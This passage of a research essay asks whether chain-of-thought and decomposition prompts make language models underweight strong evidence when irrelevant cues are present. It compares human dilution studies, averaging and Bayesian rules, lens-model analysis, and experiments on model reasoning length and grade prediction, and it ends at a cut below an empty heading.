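# Does step-by-step decomposition dilute the key evidence in model judgments?

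## What would count as diluting the key evidence?

In the psychology of judgment, dilution occurs when irrelevant information weakens the influence of good evidence. Psychologists have documented it in people since the late 1970s. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, described in the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), irrelevant details about a student made people's predictions of the student's grades less extreme. People now ask language models for judgments too, such as the probability of an event, a mark for an essay, or whether a request is dangerous. They often tell the model to write out its reasoning or answer a list of smaller questions first. Written reasoning helps with many problems in logic and arithmetic, but it is less clear that it helps when a judgment depends on one strong piece of evidence among several uninformative ones. Going through the items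 one by one gives every item some space, so the strong one may count for less than it should.

A forecaster might be asked whether a small airline that is short of money will still be flying in a year. Half of the airlines in that position survive. The forecaster knows that the airline's main lender has just renewed its credit, which lenders in the past did nine times as often for airlines that survived as for airlines that failed. The forecaster also knows that the planes are blue, the founder studied law, and the head office is on the third floor. If these last three facts are exactly as common among survivors as among failures, only the credit renewal should change the forecast.

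Suppose we ask a model the question in two ways. The first prompt asks only for a probability, and the model answers 0.9. The second asks for a comment on each fact and then a probability. The model comments sensibly on the credit, says that blue planes do not show much either way, says much the same about the law degree and the office, and concludes from a rather mixed picture that the probability is 0.63. The case and both answers are invented, but they show the pattern at issue. The final number can be wrong even if no sentence in the written reasoning is false.

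The reply to the first prompt is a direct answer, a judgment with no written reasoning before it. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, either because a prompt asked for it or because of training. A reasoning model is one trained to write long reasoning before it answers. A scratchpad is a prompt that prescribes the steps, as the second airline prompt did. Decomposition splits one judgment into sub-questions or criteria and then combines the answers. For the airline, this would have meant asking a separate question about each of the four facts and merging the replies with a formula.

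Each of the four facts is a cue, meaning any feature of a case that could inform the judgment. A cue is diagnostic if it changes the probability of the outcome and nondiagnostic if it does not. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the cue appears when the outcome is yes, divided by how often it appears when the outcome is no. The credit renewal has a ratio of 9 and the blue planes have a ratio of 1. The ratio depends on these actual frequencies, not on how relevant the cue seems to anyone. In *Fooling Yourself*, a study of how people revise beliefs while following a story, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) likewise note that a clue can be statistically uninformative and still seem relevant to the person who receives it.

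The weight of a cue is how much the judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured weights of this kind in 13 language models. They wrote scenarios in which two sources contradict each other and one has the better record of being right. Then they swapped only the records and counted how often the model's choice changed. The swap shifted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by 100 percentage points, a complete reversal. It did not shift those of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, although that model identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked separately. A model can evidently identify a cue without letting it affect the judgment, so it could call the credit renewal decisive in its chain-of-thought and still give a number that hardly depends on it.

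### Adding and averaging

What should the forecaster do with the four facts? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, and the rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9, which is a probability of 9/10. If the cues are independent of one another once the outcome is given, the forecaster can multiply in one ratio after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

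posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)). The airline's log-odds start at 0, and the credit renewal adds 2.2. Evidence of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same distance from any starting point, which is why *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses this scale for a task in which a model judges which of two urns a chip came from. The blue planes have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so they add nothing, and three hundred such facts would also add nothing.

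The rival rule is averaging. Each item has a value s, the probability that the item would suggest on its own, and a weight w, and the judgment is

J = Σ(w × s) / Σw.

The sum includes a starting impression, which is the forecaster's view before any evidence comes in. If this impression has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and the credit renewal has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, then J = (0.5 + 1.8)/3, or 0.77. Adding the three idle facts, each with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1, lowers J to (2.3 + 1.5)/(3 + 3), or 0.63, because the facts take up a share of the total weight even though they are neutral.

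That calculation contains two errors, and only the second is dilution. The first is the fall from 0.9 to 0.77, which happens before any nondiagnostic facts are added. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that the judgment is nearer to the middle of the scale than Bayes' rule would put it. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, lists three explanations for it in people. They may underrate each piece of evidence, combine the pieces badly, or avoid the ends of the scale. The further fall from 0.77 to 0.63 is dilution, since it appears only when nondiagnostic facts are present. If the lender had refused the credit, and this pointed as strongly the other way (s = 0.1), the averaging forecaster would say 0.23 without the nondiagnostic facts and 0.37 with them. The credit news therefore moves the forecast by 0.53 without those facts and by 0.27 with them, so they cut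 its weight in half. For a Bayesian, it moves the forecast by 0.8 in both cases.

Changing the planes from blue to green would not change the averaging forecaster's answer, because green also suggests 0.5, but deleting the colour would raise it. Dilution depends on whether an idle fact is present, not on its content, so an experiment that only varies the content of idle facts could miss the effect.

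The two rules also differ when all the evidence points in one direction. An average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, while Bayes' rule can give a forecast beyond all of them. Suppose the credit renewal comes first and a weaker favourable fact follows, one that would suggest 0.6 by itself. Bayes' rule raises the forecast from 0.90 to 0.93. Averaging, with a weight of 2 for the new fact, lowers it from 0.77 to 0.70, even though the fact is favourable. Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, tested for this difference by asking students to judge from two samples of parts whether a milling machine was cutting too large or too small. In the second of two experiments, 92% of the students' revisions went in the right direction when the stronger sample came last, but only 40% did when the weaker one came last. (These figures leave out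 15 of the 39 students, whose final ratings reflected only the second sample.) Lopes's explanation is that people take up one item at a time and shift their current opinion part of the way toward the value of the newest item, which produces an average without anyone computing one. A prompt that walks a model through the facts in order may lead the model to do the same, though that is an analogy and not evidence about models.

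There is some direct evidence that, in one setting, a model did not average in uninformative facts. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave Qwen3-8B the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the risk that each would need a ventilator within a day. The model saw its previous estimate and then some new information. Across 4,545 such updates, neutral information did not change the estimate. Repeated information changed it by 0.74 percentage points on average, against 45 points for strong signs of worsening. This fits Bayes' rule, under which uninformative evidence should leave an estimate unchanged. However, the result may overstate how well the model ignores such evidence, because the previous estimate was in the prompt and the model could easily repeat it after a neutral update. A forecaster who gets all the facts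 in a single list has no earlier estimate to repeat.

### Wrong weights and unsteady weights

The airline has one strong cue and three uninformative ones. Most real judgments involve many cues of middling value, and psychologists study these with Egon Brunswik's lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. The judge cannot directly observe what is being judged, such as next year's survival or a patient's intelligence, and has to view it through cues, as if through a lens. One side of the model covers each cue's validity, which is how well it predicts the true outcome, and the other covers how much the cue influences the judgment. In an early application in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median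 correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

A correlation of 0.47 might mean that the clinicians relied on the wrong features. It might also mean that they relied on the right ones but not in the same way from one patient to the next, or that inkblots contain little information about IQ. To separate these, researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one that predicts the judgments and one that predicts the outcomes. The lens model equation then splits up the judge's achievement r, the correlation between judgment and outcome. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, it is

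r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the weights that predict the outcome. Re, the predictability of the environment, is how well the best weighted sum of the cues could predict the outcome. Rs, the judge's consistency, is how closely the judgments follow the judge's own weighted sum. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It differs from zero when the judge picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue the researcher left out or cues that matter only in combination.

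Let Re be 0.8 and C be 0. A judge with perfect weights (G = 1) and poor consistency (Rs = 0.6) achieves 0.48, and so does a perfectly consistent judge (Rs = 1) with poor weights (G = 0.6). Asking the same question many times and averaging the replies would remove most of the first judge's inconsistency, but it would not help the second judge, who makes the same mistake in every reply. A researcher can do this with a language model, running the same prompt twenty times with no memory carried over between runs.

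Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model studies of human judges covering 259 task environments. Mean achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. Matching averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with fewer, while consistency showed no relation to the number of cues. So people given more cues seem to weight them less accurately, but not less consistently. This comparison is between studies with different tasks rather than within an experiment that added cues to one task, but it is consistent with the worry about long lists of considerations.

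The lens equation can miss dilution because it relies on correlations, which ignore scale. If written reasoning moved every one of a model's probabilities exactly halfway toward 0.5, G, Rs and r would not change. The equation registers dilution only when it is uneven, for example when some cases contain more idle facts than others. An even pull toward the middle shows up in the raw size of the weights and in the probabilities themselves. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), which applies the lens model to language models, uses a measure with the same limitation. Weller and Barkett estimate a model's weights from its decisions and compare them with an organisation's weights by the angle between the two lists of numbers, which does not depend on the overall size of the weights.

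*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes two causes of poor judgment in language models. A model may never encode the valid cues in its internal states, or it may encode them and then ignore them or use them in the wrong direction when it answers. Researchers can draw this distinction for models but not for people, because they can inspect a model's internal states. Laubrock found the second kind of failure when models judged whether a person or a machine had written a German text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not.

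### Four possible effects

Written reasoning could affect the weights in at least four ways, and in more than one at once. The table illustrates each effect on the airline forecast with hypothetical numbers, starting from a direct answer of 0.9.

| Effect | What happens to the weights | The forecast of 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The credit renewal loses weight because idle facts are present | 0.63, toward the middle |
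| Misweighting | An idle fact gains a weight of its own | 0.96 or 0.75, depending on how the model reads the idle fact |
| Sharpening | The weights grow | 0.99, toward the nearer end |
| No effect | The weights stay as they were | 0.9 |

Misweighting, in the wide sense, is any set of weights that does not match the validities of the cues, so dilution is a special case of it. Typically, an invalid cue gains influence. If the model treats a law degree as favourable, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 9 to 27 and the forecast rises to 0.96. If it treats the degree as equally unfavourable, the odds fall to 3 and the forecast falls to 0.75. Someone who saw only the second case would probably call it dilution, because the forecast moved toward the middle. Changing the content of the invalid cue distinguishes the two, because the forecast would change here but not under dilution.

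Zeng and Zhang's hospital study contains both tests. As described above, neutral information did not change the model's estimates. They also replaced the model's previous estimate with a number they chose, from 10% to 90%, while keeping the patient's current data the same. This number had no connection with the patient, so it was a nondiagnostic cue in the strict sense. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points, which is misweighting without dilution.

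Sharpening can mean that a model's distribution over possible answers becomes narrower or that its probabilities become more extreme. These often go together, and they are the same when there are only two answers, but on a nine-point scale a model can put nearly all its probability on a five. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely models spread their probability across the possible scores for a text. When GPT-4o scored one text at a time, the standard deviation of that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 for direct answers and 0.039 after a short chain-of-thought. For extreme probabilities, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models rarely gave mid-range values when asked for a single probability. Neither finding concerns cue weights, but both seem hard to reconcile with the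 idea that reasoning generally makes models' judgments more cautious.

Training can also raise or lower the weight a model gives to evidence, which is one reason to be careful about blaming the reasoning. When Laubrock told models how common machine-written texts were in the set, models that had completed only the first stage of training shifted their log-odds by less than Bayes' rule requires. Most of the versions trained further as assistants shifted them by more.

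The last possibility is that the reasoning does nothing because the model has already settled on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final answer from the model's internal state just before it started to write. On three of the four tasks, the classifier nearly always scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that when reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool, the decision could sometimes be predicted in a similar way before the first word of reasoning. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*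 (2026) used a task that gave no surface hint of the right answer, and a classifier at the end of the prompt did no better than chance (0.178 against 0.180).

Reasoning can still change an answer that a researcher can predict in advance. When Cox and colleagues deleted the reasoning, the answer changed in at most a fifth of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake, more than half of every model's answers flipped in one task. All of these experiments also concern verdicts or choices rather than probabilities. A model might be bound to say yes about the airline from the start and still give it a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.9.

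The effects can also cancel. If irrelevant facts halve the log-odds of the airline forecast, and the habit of arguing toward a conclusion then doubles them, the forecast returns to 0.9, and comparing the two final answers would reveal neither effect.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Most studies of chain-of-thought report whether it made answers more or less accurate. Accuracy can't reveal severe dilution if the forecasts stay on the same side of 0.5. Suppose lenders have renewed the credit of a hundred airlines, and ninety of them survive. A model that assigns each airline a 0.9 probability of survival is right ninety times, if anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. So is a model that assigns each 0.63, and so is one that assigns each 0.99. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. The three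 models score 0.090, 0.163 and 0.098. These scores show that the second and third models are worse than the first, but not that the second model's forecasts are too low and the third's too high.

Dilution can lower accuracy, but so can other faults. If a creditor acts only on forecasts above 0.8, the diluted 0.63 leads to a wrong decision about most of these airlines, and so does the 0.75 that came from misreading a law degree. Unsteady weights would also cause errors, with no systematic shift in any direction. Sharpening can lower accuracy too, by removing fine distinctions. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge which of two texts was better by scoring each one separately. When they used the average of its score distribution, it was right 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. They attribute the harm in smaller models to the loss of spread, because once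 a model has written one line of argument, its scores no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. They did not isolate that cause by experiment, but the narrower distributions fit it. A reader who saw only the two percentages could as easily have blamed dilution, which is close to the opposite of sharpening.

How much accuracy reveals about the way a model weighs evidence seems to depend on the field. Weller and Barkett compared models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 decisions about fair trials, and the models that weighed evidence more like the court tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.85). On consumer credit, the link mostly disappeared. From the same 600 applicants, half of them good risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracies were 52.5% and 48.3%. Both accuracies are near chance, so perhaps neither model had much skill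 to lose. Lack of skill cannot explain the results for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B, the two models at opposite ends of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Both answered correctly every time when a trusted record settled the facts, but when nothing settled them, one completely followed the source with the better record and the other took no account of it.

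## When do irrelevant facts and the duty to give reasons weaken human judgment?

Some of the earliest evidence of dilution in people came from problems about urns. Troutman and Shanteau (1977), in *Inferences based on nondiagnostic information*, told people what two urns contained, showed them samples, and asked how likely it was that the samples came from one urn rather than the other. Both urns were equally likely to produce some of the samples, so those samples should not have changed people's estimates. According to the literature review by Albertazzi and colleagues, they still moved the estimates toward 0.5.

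Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) used descriptions of people instead of urns. In one task, people who knew only that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions about the student's grades. Those who also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, made more moderate predictions. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) describes another task from the study, in which graduate students in social work rated how likely a client was to be a child abuser. They read diagnostic facts, such as that the client's stepfather had abused him, and nondiagnostic ones, such as that he managed a hardware store. The more nondiagnostic facts they read, the lower they rated the likelihood. Zukier found dilution again in 1982.

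In an urn problem, arithmetic can prove that a sample is neutral. These experiments on people treated a detail as nondiagnostic because other people had rated it as useless, and nobody checked whether students with many plants get different grades. The predictions also weren't about real students, so they couldn't be checked against actual grades. The experiments therefore measured how far a judgment moved, which is close to a cue weight, not how accurate it was.

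Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade experiment with 796 people, after registering their plan, and found no dilution (*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*). They gave everyone a fact that pointed to high or low grades and gave some people irrelevant facts as well, such as that the student called himself cheerful. The result puts the best-known demonstration of dilution in doubt, but the effect probably does occur in some settings. Kelly notes that other researchers have reported it in accounting, legal decisions and consumer choice, and *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) extends the work to judgments of moral character.

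### Expecting to defend a judgment

People who must defend a judgment have a reason to consider all the information they have. In earlier studies, having to defend their judgments had made people less overconfident and less attached to first impressions. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, suspected that it would make dilution worse, because people would consider the useless information too.

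They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and to rate on an 11-point scale how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Half of the students expected a recorded interview afterwards about the information they had used. The other half were promised that nobody could trace their answers. Some students received only diagnostic facts, while others also received irrelevant facts, facts that pointed the other way, or more facts that pointed the same way. The instructions gave a neutral answer for anyone who found nothing useful, which was 3.0 for Robert (about the average at Berkeley) and 6 for David. The table shows how far the average prediction was from that neutral answer.

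| Facts received | Grades, no interview | Grades, interview | Abuse, no interview | Abuse, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Diagnostic and irrelevant | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Diagnostic and contradictory | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Diagnostic and further support | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

In the grade task, irrelevant facts removed 45% of the distance when students expected no interview and 82% when they expected one. In the abuse task, the figures were 38% and 82%.

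In the other rows, students who expected an interview were no more cautious than the rest when they had diagnostic facts alone, and with further support they went further from the middle of the scale. This counts against the explanation that they retreated to the middle because they worried about looking foolish. They seem to have responded more strongly to whatever they read, useful or not. When they predicted grades, irrelevant facts brought them almost as close to 3.0 as facts that contradicted the study hours.

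All of the students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before each prediction. This makes the experiment resemble a chain-of-thought prompt, but no group answered without writing first, so the experiment can't show the effect of writing itself. Two coders scored the notes from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many interpretations a student considered and how far the student connected them. Among students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the average was 2.10 for those who expected an interview and 1.50 for the others. Within this set of students, more complex notes went with more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46). The correlation between expecting an interview and making extreme grade predictions was −0.36, and it shrank to −0.21 when Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, so complexity explained only part of the interview's effect.

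Some of the students' notes contain strained interpretations. One student thought that because Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, he was emotionally unstable and would therefore get poor grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. These students treated irrelevant facts as evidence, which is the more general kind of misweighting.

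With the details added, the average predictions for the Robert who studies 31 hours and the Robert who studies 3 hours both moved toward 3.0. A fixed misreading can't explain this, though. If cheerfulness suggested poor grades to everyone, it would lower both predictions, pushing the one for the Robert who studies 3 hours further from 3.0. Either the details had an effect just by being there, as in averaging, or students tended to read them as arguments against whatever the study hours suggested.

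Each number in the table is an average over only 20 students. Highhouse and colleagues did not find the basic effect, which weakens the case further. However, they did not test accountability, and expecting an interview might cause dilution that would not otherwise occur.

### Listing reasons and answering side questions

Giving reasons can harm a judgment even when the materials contain nothing irrelevant, because people can supply irrelevant considerations themselves. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for students who had written about something else, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision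 Making*.

In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler studied how 243 students chose college courses. Some students analyzed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler think the causes differed. Analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use. Evaluating many attributes can make judgments more moderate, so that the options look more alike. Evaluating every attribute would thus resemble dilution, while analyzing reasons would give some cues too much weight. But both experiments measured agreement with experts, which does not directly show how much weight participants gave each cue.

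Memory problems may also explain the jam result. Most students tasted all five jams before they explained any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five people gave their reasons immediately after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. It is also unclear why a student's liking for a jam should match an expert's. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude after reflection is not necessarily for the worse.

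The evidence is weak for a bolder claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. The MIT Press Reader contrasts this with a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60% picked the best option regardless of how they had thought about it.

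Sports predictions are a better test than judgments of taste because games have a winner. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the games in one round of the American college championship in 1995 and 1996. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other followed its intuition. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, by Tom Adams, reports that the group listing reasons was right 65.2% of the time and the intuition group 70.4%, while the betting market was right 78.1% of the time. Over the eight games of a round, the difference between the groups is less than half a game. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings specific knowledge to mind, which then overrides the teams' past performance. They also suggested that experts might have an automatic skill that analysis disrupts, but accuracy alone is not enough to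 distinguish the two explanations.

Kelly also examined the weights, on a much larger scale, in 19 experiments with 10,895 people and 724 professional games. Some people only picked the winner of each game, while others also predicted a detail, such as the final score or the number of hits in a baseball game. Because luck decides many games, Kelly counted "wise" picks, meaning picks of the team that the betting odds favoured, rather than correct ones. People who only picked winners made wise picks 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for people who also predicted scores. The difference is small, but it went in the same direction in 17 of the 19 experiments. Predicting other details that bear on a game, such as hits, had a similar effect (63.1%, against 64.9% for people who only picked winners, in the experiments that included such details). People who had thought about these details also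 gave less weight to predictive information, which in this analysis meant the teams' records and home advantage.

Some people had to predict something irrelevant to the game, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena. Their picks were as good as those of people who only chose winners (71.0% wise against 71.2%). This rules out fatigue as the cause, since the extra work was much the same. It also suggests that a side question does harm mainly when it seems relevant. People apparently ignored the temperature when picking winners, but they considered the expected number of hits and gave less weight to better cues.

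Such a cue can even be informative on its own. Kelly describes an experiment by Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) in which people predicted the winners of basketball games from season records and half-time scores. Those who also learned the teams' names did worse. A team's name gives some information about its chances, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the record and the score.

### Why would an irrelevant fact matter?

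The averaging rule is one possible explanation, but Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley proposed another, based on similarity. People expect poor grades from someone who resembles their picture of a poor student. Shared features increase the resemblance, and features that only the person or the picture has reduce it. A student who hardly studies fits the picture well, but fits it less well if they also keep plants and play tennis.

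If similarity causes dilution, the content of the irrelevant facts should matter, and there is evidence that it does. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the original details produced dilution because they made the person a worse example of the category. As their title indicates, details more typical of the category can eliminate or reverse the effect. Simple averaging of neutral facts can't produce a reversal, because a neutral value always pulls the judgment toward the middle. However, Kelly cites several studies in which irrelevant information made predictions worse even though similarity did not change or did not matter, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

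The conversational account explains dilution by the fact that speakers usually mention things because they matter. Someone who reads that Robert plays tennis may therefore reasonably assume that the experimenter had a reason to include it. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people positive or negative information about a product and found that adding nondiagnostic information weakened the influence of the original information. They attribute the effect partly to this assumption of relevance, and Albertazzi and colleagues cite their work among studies in which dilution depended on the conversational context. The assumption does seem to be only part of the explanation, because Tetlock and Boettger had told their students that they might not find the information useful, and irrelevant facts still changed their predictions. However, one mild disclaimer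 may have been too weak to overcome the habits of ordinary conversation.

All three explanations assume that the more moderate judgment is wrong. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual conclusion that people combine evidence badly. In its experiments, people judged likelihood ratios for simple perceptual stimuli, so each judgment can be examined on its own as well as compared with others. A drop is an error only if the starting point was right. Suppose a clue justifies a probability of 0.7, but someone who sees it alone says 0.8. If an irrelevant fact then lowers the answer to 0.72, it happens to make the judgment more accurate.

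### Neutral evidence that arrives in sequence

Dilution may depend on how the evidence is presented. LaBella and Koehler (2004) used urns, as Troutman and Shanteau had, but found that people largely ignored the neutral evidence when they revised their beliefs one step at a time. This matches the hospital study by Zeng and Zhang, in which neutral information did not change a model's estimates, but conflicts with Troutman and Shanteau's results for sequential judgments.

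Albertazzi and colleagues examined the question with 379 participants, who read about either a series of thefts with two suspects or draws from one of two urns. In each of ten rounds, participants received a signal and then reported a probability, with higher pay for more accurate reports. They knew that each signal had a 0.45 chance of favouring the truth, a 0.30 chance of favouring the alternative, and a 0.25 chance of being neutral. A diagnostic signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.45/0.30).

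For one group, the neutral signals were details of the theft investigation that mentioned neither suspect. For another group, they were white balls. A third group read the theft story with each neutral detail replaced by a message that there was no new information.

| Neutral signal appeared as | Reports that changed | Average size of the change | People who best fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
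| A detail in the story | 76.3% | 0.142 | 36.7% |
| A white ball | 63.6% | 0.103 | 21.6% |
| A no-information message | 61.7% | 0.051 | 8.9% |

After a neutral clue, many people moved their estimates all the way to 0.5 rather than just closer to it. Suppose that one suspect has attracted three more clues than the other. The odds of guilt are then 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the probability is 0.77. For a Bayesian, a neutral clue leaves the probability at 0.77, and a further clue against the same suspect raises it to 0.84. Someone who resets falls to 0.5 after the neutral clue and rises only to 0.60 after the next one. On average, participants' later reports looked more like a fresh start from 0.5 than a return to their earlier view. When Albertazzi and colleagues simulated longer sequences, the median simulated person needed 74 signals to become 95% sure of one answer with neutral story details,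 and 42 with no-information messages.

The contrast between the story and the no-information messages is the firmest result. Among people who had seen equally lopsided evidence, Albertazzi and colleagues did not find that exact resets were significantly more common in the story than in the urn problem.

Resetting is more drastic than the dilution that averaging produces, but the two can look alike in group averages. If a third of people reset from 0.77 to 0.5 and the others don't move, the average falls to 0.68, as if everyone had diluted the evidence a little. The same could happen with repeated answers from a language model, so it helps to look at the individual answers as well as their mean.

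This experiment is also difficult to explain with the conversational account. The participants knew that a neutral clue was equally likely whoever the thief was, so they had no good reason to assume that it was relevant. They might still have looked for relevance out of habit. Alternatively, a new clue might make people less sure how to read the clues they have already seen. Albertazzi and colleagues consider this uncertainty and a financial motive. Under their payment rule, a report of 0.5 earns the same amount whoever is guilty, which might attract people who distrust the stated probabilities. They did not measure either the uncertainty or the financial motive.

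### Which explanations could apply to a language model?

Averaging doesn't require human memory or motives, so it could occur in models as well as people. Similarity could also play a part, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of stereotypes. If so, how much an irrelevant fact weakens a judgment should depend on how well it fits the stereotype.

The conversational account extends easily to models. People seldom write down facts for no reason, so a model trained on their writing could learn to treat whatever is in a prompt as relevant. A scratchpad may strengthen this tendency, since asking the model to discuss the colour of an airline's planes implies that the colour matters. If so, telling the model that someone picked the facts at random should reduce the dilution. If the dilution instead comes from plain averaging, the same statement would help only if it lowered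 the weight of the irrelevant facts.

The effect of accountability is harder to extend to models, because Tetlock and Boettger's students expected to face an interviewer and a model does not. But asking a model for a justification could still lead it to write the kind of many-sided text that the students wrote. If the text itself moderated the students' predictions, it might also moderate a model's. There is less reason to expect this if the students gave moderate predictions because they wanted a defensible answer. Complexity accounted for only part of the effect in the students, so both explanations remain possible.

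The explanations that rely on memory apply less directly to models. A fading memory of the taste of jam has no obvious counterpart in a model that still has the whole prompt available. In Kelly's explanation, thinking about a detail makes it come to mind more easily in the next judgment. What a model writes about a detail stays in the text from which it produces its final number, so it could have a similar influence through a different mechanism. The financial motive for answering 0.5 has no counterpart when someone simply asks a model for a probability.

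## Does longer reasoning shift a model's weight onto irrelevant features?

If a model's remarks about an irrelevant detail can influence its answer, longer reasoning could strengthen that influence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models do worse as they write more. Most of their results concern accuracy, but for one task, predicting students' grades, they also examined which features of a student the predictions followed.

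They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they prompted the model to "think harder" or something similar, and to use its whole budget of up to 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For a budget of zero, they switched reasoning off, except in OpenAI's models, which only allow low, medium or high effort. In the natural setup, they asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning a budget. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

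Setting the reasoning budget to zero did not always make a model answer directly. In one published example, Claude Opus 4 listed several considerations in its visible reply even though reasoning was turned off. The comparison is therefore sometimes between short and long reasoning.

### Predicting grades

The grade task uses public records of each student's daily hours of study, sleep, social life, extracurricular activities and physical activity, along with their stress level and gender. The models predicted a grade from 0 to 10 for each of 500 students, one at a time. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the true grades.

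With no reasoning, Opus 4 relied only slightly on the wrong features. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, and they became less accurate. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with 16,384, which is lower than any grade in the records. In both cases, the reasoning noted that the study time was good, then raised the student's short sleep and nine hours of daily physical activity as concerns.

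Those nine hours of physical activity are probably weak evidence of how much the student exercised. Opus 4 added up the student's five activities, got exactly 24 hours, and treated this as a sign that the record made sense. But the hours also add up to exactly 24 for the other three students whose records Gema and colleagues print in full. "Physical activity" therefore seems to be whatever remains of the day after the other four activities.

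Results for the other models were mixed. In the controlled setup, longer reasoning made predictions worse for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and better for Qwen3-32B. The remaining four models showed no clear trend. In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. According to the caption under a plot of Opus 4, o3 and R1, all models declined in the controlled setup, but the text and the summary table list o3 as having no clear trend. The table counts a decline only if the error grew by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals did not overlap, so the caption may describe a decline too small or too uncertain to count.

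When the prompt also contained 16 other students with their grades, the shift largely disappeared. Opus 4's predictions kept following study hours at every reasoning budget, and o3-mini was the only model that longer reasoning still hurt. The examples may not have corrected the weights, though. In one case Opus 4 looked for the most similar student among the examples and predicted nearly the same grade, which can work without any estimate of how study or sleep affects grades.

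### What the correlations can and cannot show

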